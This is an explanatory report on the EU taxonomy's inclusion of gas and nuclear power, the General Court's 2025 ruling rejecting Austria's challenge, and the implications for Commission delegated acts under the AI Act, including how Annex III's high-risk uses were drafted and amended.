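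The Platform modelled the emissions of new gas plants over 20 years. A typical modern plant emits about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. Even the most efficient known design, at a theoretical 316 grams, would start above 270 grams, the level that the first climate act treats as significant harm to the climate. In the model, its emissions then fell to 250 grams in 2026, 194 in 2030 and 95 in 2036 as the operator mixed in cleaner gases. Because the Platform expected the permitted levels to fall as well, it concluded that the plant would never count as green.

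The Platform's members also estimated that gas plants could emit about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 over 20 years if they replaced all 166 coal plants in the EU and used their whole allowance, which the Platform called a worst case. Its example of Greece needs more caution. The members calculated that closing Greek coal plants at once would save 10 million tonnes, while the gas plants replacing them would emit 24 million. The gas figure assumes about two gigawatts of capacity using its full 20-year allowance, whereas Greece already planned to stop burning coal by 2028. The comparison is fair if renewables would otherwise have replaced the coal plants, but the new gas plants would add much less CO2 if older gas plants would have replaced them instead.

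The Platform accepted that nuclear power's emissions are close to zero but found the draft's safeguards inadequate. The draft required a plan to dispose of high-level waste by 2050 but set no minimum standards for the plan and no penalties for failing to carry it out. The Platform's members also doubted that the newest reactors would help in time. A reactor permitted in 2045 that took seven years to build, about the historical median, would open in 2052.

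As an alternative, the Platform was preparing an "amber" category for activities whose performance lies between green and harmful. This would have let investors support improvements to a gas plant without calling the plant sustainable.

### What the final act requires

The Commission presented the final act on 2 February 2022 and formally adopted it on 9 March. Three types of nuclear project can qualify:

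- advanced reactors that produce minimal waste, with no closing date;
- new reactors using the best available technology, if national authorities issue the construction permit by 2045;
- upgrades that extend the life of existing reactors, if national authorities approve them by 2040.

All of them must have life-cycle emissions below 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. Most of the waste conditions apply to the country rather than the company. The country must already have working disposal sites for low- and intermediate-level waste, a fund for waste and decommissioning, and a documented plan to have a high-level waste site operating by 2050. Life extensions require this plan only if authorities approve them after 2025. The country must report on its progress every five years, and the Commission may respond with an opinion.

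The act does not list uranium mining as an activity, and the Commission presented this omission as part of its answer to SCHEER. But a reactor that qualifies still needs uranium, and the JRC's assignment had covered the whole life cycle.

A gas-fired power plant that cannot meet the 100-gram life-cycle limit must have a construction permit by 31 December 2030 and satisfy all of these conditions:

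1. Its direct emissions are below 270 grams per kilowatt-hour, or average no more than 550 kilograms a year per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years.
2. A published comparison shows that renewables cannot supply the same power.
3. It replaces a plant that burns coal, oil or another solid or liquid fossil fuel.
4. Its capacity exceeds that of the old plant by no more than 15 per cent.
5. It switches entirely to renewable or low-carbon gases by 31 December 2035.
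6. The replacement cuts greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent over the lifetime of the new capacity.
7. The country has committed to phasing out coal power, if it still uses any.

An independent verifier must check compliance and report every year. Similar rules apply to gas plants that produce heat, alone or together with electricity, but those plants cannot use the 550-kilogram option.

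The final text differs from the draft in several places:

| Point | Draft, December 2021 | Final act, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner gases in a new power plant | At least 30% from 2026 and 55% from 2030, then a full switch by the end of 2035 | Full switch by the end of 2035, with no earlier steps |
| 55% cut in a power plant's emissions | Per kilowatt-hour | Over the lifetime of the new capacity |
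| Comparison with renewables | Renewables cannot yet "efficiently" replace the power | Published comparison with the most cost-effective feasible alternative, open to consultation |
| Accident-tolerant fuel in reactors with extended lives | Required, with no start date | Required from 2025 |
| Plan for high-level waste | Detailed steps | Detailed steps, plus technical solutions, responsibilities, progress indicators, costs and financing |

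The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the EU Taxonomy Complementary Climate Delegated Act* (2022) describes some of these changes as making the criteria "more flexible", to reflect what technology could deliver. The fuller waste plan and the stronger rules on verifiers' independence partly met the Platform's objections. The main change on gas, dropping the 2026 and 2030 steps, went against them. The Platform's model had included those steps. Without them, the most efficient plant in that model may keep emitting 316 grams until the end of 2035, provided it stays within its allowance.

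The investor network PRI judged that the criteria had "not changed materially". Genicot reports in *Platform on Sustainable Finance chairman deplores clear abandonment of scientific approach* that Fabian thought gas and nuclear power might have a role in a changing economy, but that "their place is not in the Green Taxonomy". The act was also one of the grievances that led BirdLife to leave the Platform in September 2022.

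### How a gas plant can fail the limit and still qualify

A typical plant that emits 350 grams for every kilowatt-hour it generates fails the 270-gram limit. But the first condition also accepts a plant that emits no more than 550 kilograms a year per kilowatt of capacity. The typical plant can meet that limit by running at full power for no more than about 1,570 hours a year (550 divided by 0.35), or 18 per cent of the time, while still emitting 350 grams per kilowatt-hour.

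The table compares it with two plants that run for half the year. The plant emitting 265 grams would have to burn some low-carbon gas, because no conventional plant emits that little on fossil gas alone.

| Direct emissions per kWh | Hours a year at full power | Emissions a year per kW | Meets the first condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 g | 1,570 | 550 kg | Yes, through the annual allowance |
| 350 g | 4,380 | 1,533 kg | No |
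| 265 g | 4,380 | 1,161 kg | Yes, through the 270-gram limit |

The limit of 270 grams per unit of electricity alone would exclude every conventional gas-fired power plant. Under the act, however, a plant can instead meet a limit on annual emissions per unit of capacity, which conventional plants can do if they run seldom enough. This alternative makes sense because a plant that runs only when wind and sun fall short can emit less in total than a cleaner plant that runs for much longer, and in the table it emits less than half as much.

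The allowance is weak because it is averaged over 20 years. It adds up to 11 tonnes per kilowatt, with no limit for any single year. The same plant could open in January 2026, burn fossil gas until the end of 2035 and then switch to hydrogen, which releases no CO2 when burned. That would let it use the whole allowance in its first ten years and run for about 3,140 hours a year during that period, twice as long as in the first example. Investors would have to trust that the plant would switch. Verifiers must check each year that it is on a "credible trajectory", but the EU Platform had warned that nobody could reclassify money already invested if the plan failed.

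Even when spread evenly over the years, the limit of 1,570 hours a year may change little. It is about three times the 500 hours that the Platform gives as the yearly maximum for a peaking plant, which runs only when demand is highest. In many EU countries, modern gas plants already run for much less time than the allowance permits. The first condition would not affect how operators run those plants, so any restriction would have to come from the other six conditions.

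### Governments for and against

France led the governments that wanted nuclear power on the list. Spain, Austria, Luxembourg and Denmark opposed it, according to *Only a Sith deals in absolutes* (2023), from the think-tank network EPICENTER. Germany, which was closing its last reactors, rejected the nuclear label but wanted gas as a bridge away from coal. Several governments in central and eastern Europe that still depended on coal also supported gas.

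The Commission put nuclear power and gas into one act. Governments could not amend it, so one that supported only one of the two energy sources had to accept both or lose both. Separate acts would have allowed separate objections, but both acts might have survived anyway, because an objection in the Council needed 20 governments and EPICENTER names four opponents.

Supporters of including an energy source did not always accept the criteria for it. The Dutch Directoraat-generaal Klimaat en Energie, the government's climate and energy department, supported the inclusion of nuclear power but raised "significant issues" with the criteria. The first was the 2050 date for a high-level waste site, but the Commission kept that date.

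### The vote of 6 July 2022

Opposition in Parliament had formed while the act was still a draft. The Socialists and Democrats' *S&D comments on draft Taxonomy Complementary Delegated Act* (2022) criticised the inclusion of nuclear energy and the "very broad thresholds" for gas. In mid-June Parliament's economic and environment committees backed an objection, as FASI's *EU Parliament backs green label to gas and nuclear* reports.

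The full Parliament rejected the objection on 6 July. The European Parliament's *Taxonomy* (2022) records 278 votes for it, 328 against and 33 abstentions. Blocking the act required 353 votes, a majority of all seats. The objection would also have failed under a simple majority of votes cast, even if everyone who abstained had supported it.

Some of the 328 members may have accepted one energy source for the sake of the other, though some headlines presented the result as an endorsement, such as DW's *European Parliament backs 'green' gas and nuclear energy* (2022). The Council did not object either before the period for objections ended on 11 July. The act appeared in the Official Journal four days later (European Commission, 2022). Austria and Luxembourg had already announced that they would go to court, according to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament fails to vote down the Taxonomy* (2022).

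### Arguments for and against inclusion

The Commission argued that Europe still had to replace many coal plants, and that a list limited to technologies that were already clean would not help with that. In its modelling, gas supplies 22 per cent of the EU's energy consumption in 2030 and 9 per cent in 2050, by which time operators must capture or otherwise abate its emissions. The Commission also argued that nuclear power provides steady, low-carbon electricity and that ageing reactors need upgrades or replacements. It added that the label forces nobody to invest, and that investors who object to gas or nuclear can avoid them because companies must report these activities separately.

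The Platform replied that an energy source can be necessary without being sustainable. Owners already planned to close 59 gigawatts of coal capacity in Europe by 2035, and a new gas plant can meet the criteria even if the plant it replaces was due to close anyway. It could therefore earn the label for a reduction that would have happened without it. The Commission's figures show how much gas Europe may burn, but they do not show that a particular plant makes a substantial contribution to climate goals.

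The main objection to inclusion is that investors treat a project as green today because of what its owner, or a government, promises to do by 2035 or 2050. If a gas plant never switches fuel, or a country never opens its nuclear waste site, the project will already have benefited. There may also be too little clean fuel for gas plants to switch to. Platform members estimated that replacing all the gas with biogas made from crops would take about 80 per cent of the EU's arable land. That would leave hydrogen as the main substitute, and some ways of making hydrogen cause high emissions that the 270-gram and 550-kilogram limits do not count.

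The European Commission answered that the climate crisis was too urgent to wait for an amber category to be created, and that it should make full use of existing law. It also relied on the combined effect of the conditions and on yearly verification. Its supporters added that no waste repository could ever satisfy critics who insisted on observed proof that it works for thousands of years.

These replies are more convincing for nuclear power than for gas. A reactor produces low-carbon electricity from its first day, and the doubt is about waste, which a country that already has reactors must manage anyway. A gas plant that relies on the second route starts with emissions well above the green limit, and its claim to the label depends on a future supply of clean fuel that its owner may not control.

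### Did the label change investment?

There is little evidence on whether the label changed what companies built or the interest they paid. Their separate reports on gas and nuclear power show only how much of their turnover and spending meets the criteria.

The effect of adding gas and nuclear power to the list may be modest. The EU Platform observed in 2022 that sustainable investors often excluded gas, nuclear power or both, and the change does not oblige them to alter their policies. Governments also make many of the decisions about nuclear projects and remain free to choose their own energy mix. The seven conditions for gas limit how many plants could benefit.

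Timing makes any effect of the label harder to isolate. Russia invaded Ukraine between the Commission's presentation of the act in February 2022 and its formal adoption in March, and the energy crisis that followed changed the price of gas and governments' views on energy security. A rise in nuclear investment or a fall in gas investment afterwards could have happened without the label. A better test would compare the borrowing costs of similar projects just inside and just outside the criteria, before and after January 2023.

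## Austria v Commission: what a delegated act may decide

Austria challenged the nuclear and gas act in the EU's General Court on 7 October 2022, three months after Parliament let it pass. The General Court is the lower of the EU's two courts, and a losing party can appeal to the Court of Justice. Luxembourg was Austria's only supporter, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025). Nine governments, including those of France, Poland and Finland, supported the Commission.

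The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 7 October 2022 — Austria v Commission* (2023) lists Austria's 16 pleas, or legal arguments, eight on nuclear power and eight on gas. Austria argued that including nuclear power was too political for a delegated act, that the Commission had skipped required steps, and that its scientific assessment was wrong. The EU General Court rejected every plea in *Autriche c. Commission* (2025), its judgment of 10 September 2025 in Case T-625/22.

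René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament, had sued separately over the same act. He argued that it breached the treaty's limits on delegation and his right to take part in lawmaking. The court dismissed his case in 2023 because he lacked standing, according to *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* (2025), a note by the German Bundestag's research service. Governments do not have to show standing, so the court could rule on the delegation question in Austria's case.

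### What the judges check

The court decides for itself what a word in the Regulation means, but it allows the Commission broad discretion in complex technical assessments. It annuls the act over such an assessment only if the Commission relied on incorrect facts, misused its powers or made a "manifest error of assessment".

To prove a manifest error, a challenger needs evidence strong enough to make the Commission's assessment implausible, not just a better argument for a different limit. If one sound study supports the Commission's limit and another supports a stricter one, the challenge fails.

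The Commission's discretion has limits. The judges also check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and supports its conclusions. The Commission must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially. A challenger may therefore do better by showing that the Commission overlooked something than by arguing that it gave something too little weight.

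### Was nuclear power too political?

Austria argued that the treaty required the Parliament and the Council to decide for themselves whether nuclear power belonged on the green list. It added that they had already done so by leaving nuclear power out of the Regulation's categories.

The EU General Court began with the test for an essential element. An element is essential if it requires political choices that belong to the legislators because they involve weighing conflicting interests. It is also essential if it allows interference with fundamental rights that is serious enough to need the legislators' approval. The judges must identify such elements from objective factors, taking account of the field concerned.

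The court found that the essential elements of the Taxonomy Regulation include the environmental objectives, the four conditions for the label and the requirements that technical screening criteria must meet. Parliament and Council had settled all of these. They had excluded only electricity from solid fossil fuels and left the list open to every other technology. They could therefore delegate the tasks of choosing the activities and writing criteria for each.

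Austria pointed out that governments were deeply divided over nuclear power. The judges considered this irrelevant because the treaty reserves the essential elements of a subject for legislators, not its controversial ones. They also reasoned that a law that had to list every existing or possible technology would soon be out of date.

The court rejected two further arguments. Austria claimed that Article 10(1) contained a complete list of qualifying activities, but the court read it as describing the ways an activity can help the climate. Austria also claimed that the act interfered with financial firms' property and their freedom to do business, but offered no evidence of serious interference.

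The court's test depends on what the legislators wrote and hardly at all on how much they disagreed. If controversy alone made a question essential, a government could take almost any decision away from the Commission by opposing it loudly enough. But the test also lets legislators hand over a question because they cannot agree on it, as long as they set the general conditions for answering it. Parliament and Council left the question of nuclear power to the Commission after failing to settle it themselves, and the court treated the open wording as a political choice they were entitled to make.

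### Procedure and consultation

Austria complained that the Commission had wrongly omitted an impact assessment and a public consultation, and had not involved the Platform and the national experts enough. It also said the Commission had failed to check the act against the Union's climate targets, as the European Climate Law requires.

The court found no breach. Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy and natural gas* reports that the judges noted the Commission had used the Joint Research Centre's report, taken advice from several expert bodies, drafted an impact assessment and consulted the public at different stages. The Commission published no impact assessment for the nuclear and gas act, so the judges were apparently referring to the one for the first climate act. If so, the court accepted that the Commission could rely on earlier work on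 a different act.

The answer is generous to the Commission, given the Platform's short deadline. But the Commission only had to consult the experts, so the Platform's opposition to the act did not show that the consultation was unlawful.

### What counts as an alternative

Austria argued that the "transitional" category was meant for carbon-intensive activities and could not cover nuclear power, whose emissions are already low. The court disagreed, relying on the Regulation's wording and aim of moving to a climate-neutral economy.

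A more consequential dispute was over the Commission's claim that low-carbon alternatives were not available "at a sufficient scale". Austria objected that the taxonomy classifies investments and has nothing to do with energy security. The judges replied that the EU treaty makes security of supply an aim of energy policy, and that the Commission must respect this aim when it carries out the Regulation. They also reasoned that an alternative is "feasible" only if it is practicable and available. In their reading, an activity can be transitional if no realistic alternative would let the Union keep meeting its energy needs.

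The Platform had rejected the same phrase in 2022. The phrase's meaning is a legal question, so the judges decided it themselves instead of deferring to the Commission, and their reading makes the category much wider. Wind and solar power are growing quickly, but under this reading they disqualify nuclear power and gas only if they can replace them reliably and on a large enough scale. Whether they can do so with storage and better grids is a technical question, on which the Commission again has discretion.

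Austria also argued that reactors permitted as late as 2045 would come too late to help limit warming to 1.5°C. The court said that Austria's only support for this was a statement by the Platform, and that reactors can reduce the use of dirtier fuels. It cited the 2023 UN climate conference, COP28, where the parties to the Paris Agreement included nuclear power among the technologies they wanted adopted faster. The conference took place more than a year after the Commission adopted the act, but the court used it to interpret the Regulation in line with the Paris Agreement.

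The court added that even if the reactors did come too late, an act is not unlawful merely because it is ineffective. This is hard to reconcile with a law that grants the label only for a substantial contribution to climate goals. But the court had already rejected Austria's argument on other grounds, so the result did not depend on this point.

### How the court handled conflicting experts

The Commission's advisers had disagreed about nuclear power. The judges found that the Commission's conclusions had a plausible scientific basis, and did not try to decide whose science was best.

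Austria cited three studies to argue that nuclear power and renewables hinder each other. Linklaters reports that the Commission relied on research supporting the opposite conclusion, and the court deferred to the Commission. The judges found that disagreement in the scientific literature is not enough to overturn the Commission's analysis.

Both sides could draw support from the Technical Expert Group's report. The judgment quotes the report's finding that the evidence for nuclear power's climate benefits was abundant and clear. Austria could point to the same experts' doubts about waste, but the Joint Research Centre had since examined that question. If the Commission had not ordered that further study, Austria would have had a stronger case that relevant evidence was missing.

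The Commission will therefore often need only one competent report in its favour to defend a boundary. A dissenting report helps a challenger most if it identifies a factual mistake or an issue the Commission never examined.

Notre Affaire à Tous' *République d'Autriche c. Commission* (2026), a case note from a French environmental law group, calls the judges "very protective" of the Commission. It says they dismissed Austria's scientific arguments either as differences of opinion within the Commission's discretion or as inadequately supported. For example, the judges called the argument that more frequent droughts would affect reactors too speculative.

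### Nuclear safety and waste

The Regulation requires criteria based on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a risk before anyone has fully proved it. Austria argued that a green label should therefore require more protection than ordinary nuclear law. The EU General Court held that the principle is a method for dealing with uncertainty and does not prescribe a particular level of protection. Scientists assess the risk, and political institutions decide how much of it society should accept. The institutions must aim for a high level of protection but need not eliminate all risk.

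The court also found that the Regulation allows the Commission to base its tests for significant harm on the minimum requirements of existing EU law. The Commission may set stricter tests but does not have to. Austria had acknowledged that the act went beyond existing law in some respects. The court held that the Commission had taken sufficient account of the risks from accidents and high-level waste.

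This part of the ruling concerns avoiding harm and does not establish that obeying the law also counts as a substantial contribution to climate goals. The distinction matters little for nuclear power, because a reactor contributes through its low emissions.

Austria had more textual support for its complaint about the life cycle. The Regulation requires criteria to take account of the production, use and end of life of an activity's products and services. The court nevertheless held that the Commission did not have to consider uranium mining, enrichment or fuel transport, which the judges regarded as separate activities before or after power generation. Nor did it have to assess sabotage, armed conflict or the spread of nuclear weapons. The judges noted that the Commission had treated other forms of energy generation in the same way. This is consistent, but it leaves part of each energy source's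 environmental impact outside the assessment.

### Gas and the gradual approach

Austria challenged the two emission limits that allow some gas plants onto the list without meeting the ordinary 100-gram limit. It argued that these limits were incompatible with the 1.5°C goal, ignored emissions outside the plant and did not reflect the best performance in the sector. It also warned that gas plants would delay cleaner alternatives and could become worthless before the end of their working lives.

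The court accepted what the Court of Justice of the European Union calls "a gradual approach based on a reduction of greenhouse gas emissions in stages". A plant can qualify without being nearly carbon-free when it opens, if the criteria move electricity generation from coal to gas and then to low-carbon fuels while keeping the supply secure. The judges held that Austria had not shown that the criteria were unsuitable for reducing emissions in this way.

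The court also accepted that the limits matched the best available technology, the Deutscher Bundestag reports. Notre Affaire à Tous notes with disapproval that plants with emission controls that others lack do not set the standard. This makes the test easier to pass, since the cleanest plant in a sector may be clean because of such controls. The court did not require the Commission to count methane leaks from gas extraction and transport either.

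The Regulation provides a basis for the gradual approach, since it refers to phasing out emissions and requires transitional activities to follow a credible path to climate neutrality. But after the Commission dropped the draft's intermediate fuel targets, the only fuel deadline for a new power plant was the end of 2035. The judges required a plausible route to lower emissions, but no proof that clean fuel would be available by then.

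### Did the ruling give the Commission too much power?

EREF (2025), a federation of renewable energy producers, called the judgment "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear". It argued that the Commission could now use delegated acts to decide politically sensitive questions without the proper legislative process. Its members compete with nuclear power and gas for investment, but its constitutional argument does not depend on their interests.

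The reply is that Parliament and the Council created the Commission's power, decided what to exclude and could have blocked the act. They could also have negotiated a new law that excluded nuclear power and gas.

This is a good answer to the charge that the Commission acted without authority, but the failed objection does not show that the legislators agreed with the result. Judicial review does not make up for that, so the Commission can set a contested boundary that no majority has approved and no judge has found to be the best one.

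### The appeal and the other cases

Austria has appealed, as Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over "Green" Nuclear Power* reported on 20 November 2025. The environment minister, Norbert Totschnig, called the classification of nuclear power as sustainable "a misguided path", according to Vienna.at. The appeal can raise only points of law, so Austria can ask the Court of Justice to reconsider what counts as an essential element, a feasible alternative or a life cycle, but not simply to weigh the scientific evidence again. The act remains in force during the appeal.

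The General Court decided two other taxonomy cases on the same day as Austria's. ClientEarth brought one over bioenergy, chemicals and plastics, and several groups brought the other against the criteria for wind power, which set no limit on CO2 emissions and rely on qualitative tests. Linklaters reports that the court rejected both challenges and considered the wind criteria to be within the Commission's discretion.

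In April 2023, environmental groups brought further cases about gas and nuclear power, T-214/23 and T-215/23. According to ClientEarth's *Coming up*, the charity sued over gas with WWF, Transport & Environment and the German group BUND, and the court paused their case until it had ruled on Austria's. Like Austria, they argue that the Commission failed to examine low-carbon alternatives properly and neither carried out nor published the climate check. The court rejected similar arguments in Austria's case, so the groups' prospects depend heavily on the appeal. Another case, T-449/24, concerns the criteria for aviation and shipping and was pending in February 2026, according to MLex's *Court issues report in challenge to EU green investment rules* (2026).

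Dassault Aviation, which makes private and business jets, has had more success in challenging the Commission's exclusion of those jets from the transitional category. The General Court annulled the exclusion on 24 June 2026, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU green taxonomy* (2026) reports. The Commission had compared the jets' CO2 emissions per passenger-kilometre with those of other forms of transport. The judges objected that this measure does not appear in the Taxonomy Regulation and concerns flying aircraft, while the listed activity is manufacturing them. The Commission had also ignored the jets' ability to use sustainable fuels and had admitted that it needed to do more analysis.

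The Dassault ruling shows that the court will overturn a boundary if the Commission uses the wrong measure or overlooks a relevant fact. The judges also doubted that trains or scheduled flights were true alternatives to business jets, which differ in speed and flexibility. In the Austrian ruling, the court had similarly accepted that renewables were not yet a full alternative to nuclear power. Requiring a substitute to match the original more closely allows more activities to count as transitional.

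### What this could mean for the AI Act

The EU courts have not settled how this reasoning applies to delegated acts under the AI Act, so the following is analysis rather than established law. The main question is how much judges can check under the wording of a power.

A long list of criteria does not necessarily limit the Commission's discretion. The Taxonomy Regulation sets eleven requirements for the Commission's criteria, from scientific evidence to ease of use, and some of them conflict, so the Commission can defend many different boundaries by giving one requirement more weight. A condition that the Commission must satisfy before acting is a stricter limit. If it may add a use to a high-risk list only when that use poses at least as much risk as those already listed, a court can check whether it made the comparison. The Dassault ruling suggests that a court might also object if the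 Commission relied on a measure unrelated to the law's conditions.

Evidence requirements vary in how easily courts can enforce them. The taxonomy demands "conclusive scientific evidence", but the Commission satisfied the court with expert reports that other experts disputed. A duty to produce concrete evidence for a specific claim, such as that a certain kind of recruitment software poses no significant risk, would be easier to enforce. The judges could check whether the evidence existed and whether it concerned that kind of software. They would probably still defer to the Commission if studies of the software disagreed.

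A bar on lowering protection would make the existing level the minimum. The taxonomy had no such bar, and Austria could not derive a minimum level of protection from the precautionary principle. With such a bar, judges could require the Commission to compare the protection people had before an amendment with what they would have after it. The comparison would be harder if the law protected only the "overall" level, because the Commission could argue that a new safeguard in one area made up for a loss in another. The bar would not help a company that thought a change too strict.

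The argument about essential elements might be somewhat stronger under the AI Act. Parliament and Council wrote the first version of Annex III, so a challenger could point to a choice they had made. But they also gave the Commission express power to amend the annex, so an objection to a single changed entry would be weak. An amendment that removed most of a sensitive area would be easier to attack. Fundamental rights might also matter more than they did in Austria's case, because the listed uses affect people's access to jobs and credit. However, removing a use from the list would take away a safeguard without directly interfering with anyone's rights, and it is unclear whether that would be enough to support the argument.

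Judges would probably have the least to review if the delegated power were one to update a computing threshold. The EU General Court gave the need for a law to keep up with technology as one reason for allowing delegation, and it defers on the kind of technical assessment that choosing a new number would involve.

The right to sue could matter as much as the wording. Dassault could bring its case because the exclusion affected its reporting duties and possibly its access to funding. A company whose software the Commission added to the high-risk list might make a similar argument. Groups opposed to a removal would find it harder to sue, because the review procedure that environmental groups used against the taxonomy criteria covers only breaches of environmental law. A digital rights group would probably have to persuade a government to sue, or bring a case in a national court and hope the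 judges referred the question to the EU courts.

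## Annex III: which uses of AI are listed as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act classifies AI by its use, whatever the underlying technology. It lists software that ranks job applicants, for example, but not software that uses the same technology to recommend films.

### Areas and listed uses

The annex lists 25 uses of AI in eight areas. The table condenses the wording of *Annex III* from an annotated copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group. The last column gives examples of related AI that is not on the list.

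| Area | Listed uses, in short | Related AI that is not listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting them by sensitive traits; recognising emotions | Checking that one person is who they claim to be |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Forecasting electricity prices |
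| 3. Education | Admission; marking; choosing a level of education; detecting cheating in tests | A language app for private study |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment; decisions on promotion, dismissal and working terms; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring staff | Payroll software |
| 5. Essential services | Public benefits; credit scoring; life and health insurance; emergency calls and triage | Pricing motor insurance |
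| 6. Law enforcement | Assessing who may offend or become a victim; lie detectors; evaluating evidence; profiling | Cameras that detect traffic offences |
| 7. Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors; assessing the risk a traveller poses; examining applications; identifying people | Verifying travel documents |
| 8. Justice and democracy | Helping judges research and apply the law; influencing elections and voters | Organising a campaign's logistics |

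Under Annex III, a system is high-risk only if its use is listed, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the same reading. The area headings do not make a system high-risk by themselves, but they limit which uses the Commission can add later. A system with a listed use can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk.

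Being on the list does not make a use lawful. The entries on biometrics, law enforcement and migration cover a use only where other EU or national law permits it. A police force that wants to use a lie detector still needs a legal basis for it.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the provider's duties begin before the system goes on sale. The provider must manage risks, check that its training data are suitable, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a quality management system and an entry in an EU database. It must complete a conformity assessment, which it does itself except for some biometric systems that need an outside body. After the sale, it must monitor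 the system and report serious incidents. Public bodies that use listed systems, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must first assess the effect on fundamental rights.

### How four entries changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The two institutions then negotiated the text that became law in 2024.

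Both added and deleted uses. The Council of the EU (2022) removed three uses by police and border authorities from the list: detecting deepfakes, analysing crime data and verifying travel documents. It added critical digital infrastructure, as well as life and health insurance. The table follows four entries through the process.

| Entry | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Law, 2024 |
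|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems of very large platforms | Absent | Absent | Listed for social media | Absent |
| Credit scoring | Listed, except small providers' own systems | Listed, with a similar exception | Listed, except for fraud detection | As in Parliament's text |
| Life and health insurance | Absent | Risk assessment and pricing, except small firms' own systems | Decisions on eligibility | Risk assessment and pricing, with no exception for small firms |
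| Emotion recognition | Listed for police and migration authorities | Listed for the same authorities | Banned in four settings, listed elsewhere | Banned at work and in education, listed elsewhere |

**Recommender systems** choose which posts and videos each user sees. Deloitte reports that they were a recent addition to the compromise text that members of Parliament voted on in May 2023. The plenary version, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), covered social media platforms that the Commission had designated as "very large" under the Digital Services Act, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Parliament reasoned that platforms of this size can strongly influence public opinion and elections.

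Negotiators dropped the entry, most likely because the Digital Services Act already requires these platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their algorithms. The overlap is only partial, since the AI Act also sets technical requirements that a system must meet before release.

Parliament kept its other addition to the same area, AI intended to influence elections or voters. That entry depends on a system's intended purpose, so it does not cover an ordinary recommender system, whose operator wants people to keep watching. Any effect on how they vote is a side effect.

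Every version of the list included credit scoring. The official reasons, in a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, are that scores determine people's access to money and essential services and may perpetuate discrimination by ethnic origin, gender, disability or age. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*, a handbook chapter, adds that consumers often don't know what a system will infer from their data, and that the system may reproduce a bias without its designers noticing.

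Only the exception to the credit-scoring entry changed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) left out systems that small providers put into service for their own use, on the grounds that their impact was very limited and customers had alternatives. The Council kept this exception and defined "small" more precisely. Parliament deleted it and excluded fraud detection instead. A scoring tool that a small lender builds for its own use would therefore have been exempt under the 2021 proposal but is now listed as high-risk. The current rule is easier to defend from the borrower's point of view, because a biased refusal does the same damage whatever the size of the lender.

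The recital gives no clear reason for excluding fraud detection from the high-risk list. It refers to systems "provided for by Union law", which suggests that legislators did not want to burden banks for work they are legally expected to do. The annex does not include this condition, so its exception looks wider than the recital's.

**Life and health insurance.** The Council, where Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021, added this entry to the Commission's proposal. The first compromise text, from the Council of the EU (2021), covered setting premiums, underwriting and assessing claims for insurance in general. PYMNTS, a financial news outlet, calls insurance a "heated topic" in the Council and reports that a final edit narrowed the entry to risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Other insurance stayed under the sector's own rules.

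The industry still objected. On the day the Council agreed its position, Insurance Europe complained in *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022) that, apart from a narrow use in digital infrastructure, insurance was the only sector the Council had added without a proper impact assessment. The complaint about procedure was fair, but it did not show that the risk was small. According to the recital, the entry is there because badly designed systems can seriously affect people's livelihoods and lead to financial exclusion.

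Parliament proposed listing AI used to decide who is eligible for insurance, so an insurer could have argued that software that accepts every applicant but charges some far more was not on the list. The law uses the Council's wording, which explicitly covers pricing. That wording has no exception for fraud detection, so an insurer's pricing system stays high-risk even if it also looks for fraud, as William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* points out. Fraud detection avoids high-risk status only if it is done by a separate system with its own purpose.

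The 2021 proposal regulated emotion recognition mostly through transparency, requiring those who used such a system to tell the people exposed to it. Emotion recognition was high-risk only when police or migration authorities used it, and the Council left that largely unchanged. Parliament went much further, and *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes how its members expanded the list of banned practices. They proposed banning emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, and classifying it as high-risk everywhere else.

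Parliament wanted to restrict emotion recognition mainly because it doubted the science. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so software that infers feelings from a face or voice may be unreliable and discriminatory. Employees and pupils are also in a poor position to refuse it. The final law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists every other use as high-risk, including the police and border uses that Parliament wanted to ban. For example, a shop may analyse its customers' emotions if the system meets the high-risk requirements, but it may not analyse its cashiers' emotions.

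### The test for adding or removing a use

The Commission may add or modify a use only if two conditions hold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. People must intend to use the system in one of the eight areas. The system must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that is "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from systems already on the list. To judge the second condition, the Commission must take account of:

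- the system's intended purpose, and how widely people use it or are likely to;
- the kind and amount of data, especially sensitive personal data;
- how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it;
- harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about harm, as shown for example by documented allegations;
- how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on one group;
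- whether people depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out;
- imbalances of power, and the vulnerability of those affected;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
- the size and likelihood of the benefits;
- whether existing EU law already provides redress, other than damages, or substantially reduces the risk.

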